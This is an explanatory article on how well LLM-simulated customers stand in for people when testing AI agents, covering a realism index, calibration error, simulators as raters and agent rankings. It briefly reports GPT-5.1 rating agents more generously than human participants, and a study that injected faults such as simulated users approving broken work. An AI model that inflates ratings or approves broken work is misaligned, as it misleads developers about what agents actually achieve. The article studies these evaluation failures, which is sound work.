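Outside OpenAI's GPT series, a model's general ability poorly predicted its score on the index. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. Among the GPT models, scores tended to rise with ability, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

The agent's success rate with a high-scoring simulator may also differ from its rate with people, because calibration error makes up only one-sixth of the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between batches of people, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was 11.9. A tester who wants to predict how often the agent will succeed with people would have reason to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though its conversations were much less like people's.

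Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found the same split when they reused 483 of the human conversations. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer and no persona, the agent's success rate differed by 9 points from its rate with people. A set of personas designed for realism made the simulated customers much harder to tell from people but increased the difference to 22 points.

The index can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or pursuing a different goal. The behavioral part of the index detected none of them. The users in their study were people building apps, games and designs with an agent, so the index might do better in customer service, which it was designed for.

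Telling the simulator to act more like a person doesn't seem to solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the Carnegie Mellon researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Training may work better than instructions. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a small model trained to play users, whose calibration error on tau-bench was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5.

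### Simulators as raters

Developers also use simulators to rate the agent, as a customer might in a survey. In the Carnegie Mellon study, each participant filled in a questionnaire after the conversation, and language models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 rated the experience too generously. Its scores were higher than the participants' by 1.11 points on a three-point scale for the agent's resemblance to a human, and by 0.83 points on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than the participants in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

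People's ratings also often disagreed with the database check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and judged 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful. The researchers reasonably conclude that the check misses much of what customers care about. But customers can't see the database, so they may be satisfied with an agent that has returned the wrong item.

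In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) found evidence of this in simulated conversations from tau-bench's successor. Three people rated 150 transcripts, and 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfactory had failed the task. The failure rate for the whole sample was almost the same (57.3%), so their satisfaction gave no information about success. A simulator that rated agents exactly as people do could help a developer make customers happier, but it would be a poor test of whether customers got what they asked for.

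### Can simulated customers rank agents?

The Carnegie Mellon researchers still defend simulation for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents, as long as people confirm any claim about real users. The speed and repeatability are hard to dispute, and Yao and colleagues paid only about 60 cents per task for the agent and simulator together in 2024. But broad comparisons are useful only if the simulator ranks agents roughly as people would.

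Neither study can show whether it does, because each has human conversations with only one agent. The Carnegie Mellon researchers repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulators, and those simulators ranked in largely the same order on the index. But this ranks simulators rather than agents, and the researchers had no conversations between people and Gemini for comparison. Kantharuban and Mueller, who relied on the same human data, say that studies with several agents are still needed.

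Bodhwani and colleagues compared far more agents, 25 configurations of 14 models, but had no human customers. An LLM judge ranked the agents in almost the same order as the database check did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation barely changed when a different model played the customer. But when two agents' success rates were within ten points of each other, the judge preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs. The database check can also fail to separate similar agents. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examined four systems on the successor test and found too little data to tell which system was better in any of the six pairs.

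The most direct evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose real users were working on their own projects rather than playing a part. They ranked nine agents by how often users accepted, corrected or rejected the work, using about 1,000 real sessions per agent. They then ranked the same agents with each of six simulators. The best simulator's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the real one, so it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 had a tau of 0.44, or 26 of 36 pairs, although it behaved more like real users. Of the six simulators, the small model from *MIMESIS* agreed least with the real ranking, despite its low calibration error on tau-bench.

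These results support using a good simulator to separate strong agents from weak ones, at least for that kind of work. They give much less reason to trust it with two similar agents. The Carnegie Mellon researchers recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. But suppose three people each do 50 tasks with every agent, and the agents succeed about 64% of the time. With 150 conversations per agent, the margin of error on the difference between two agents is

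$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.64\times 0.36}{150}}\approx 0.11$$

or 11 points either way, if the conversations are independent. Even with all 165 tasks, it would be about six. A small human check could therefore catch a simulator that badly misjudged an agent, but it couldn't settle the order of two agents a few points apart.
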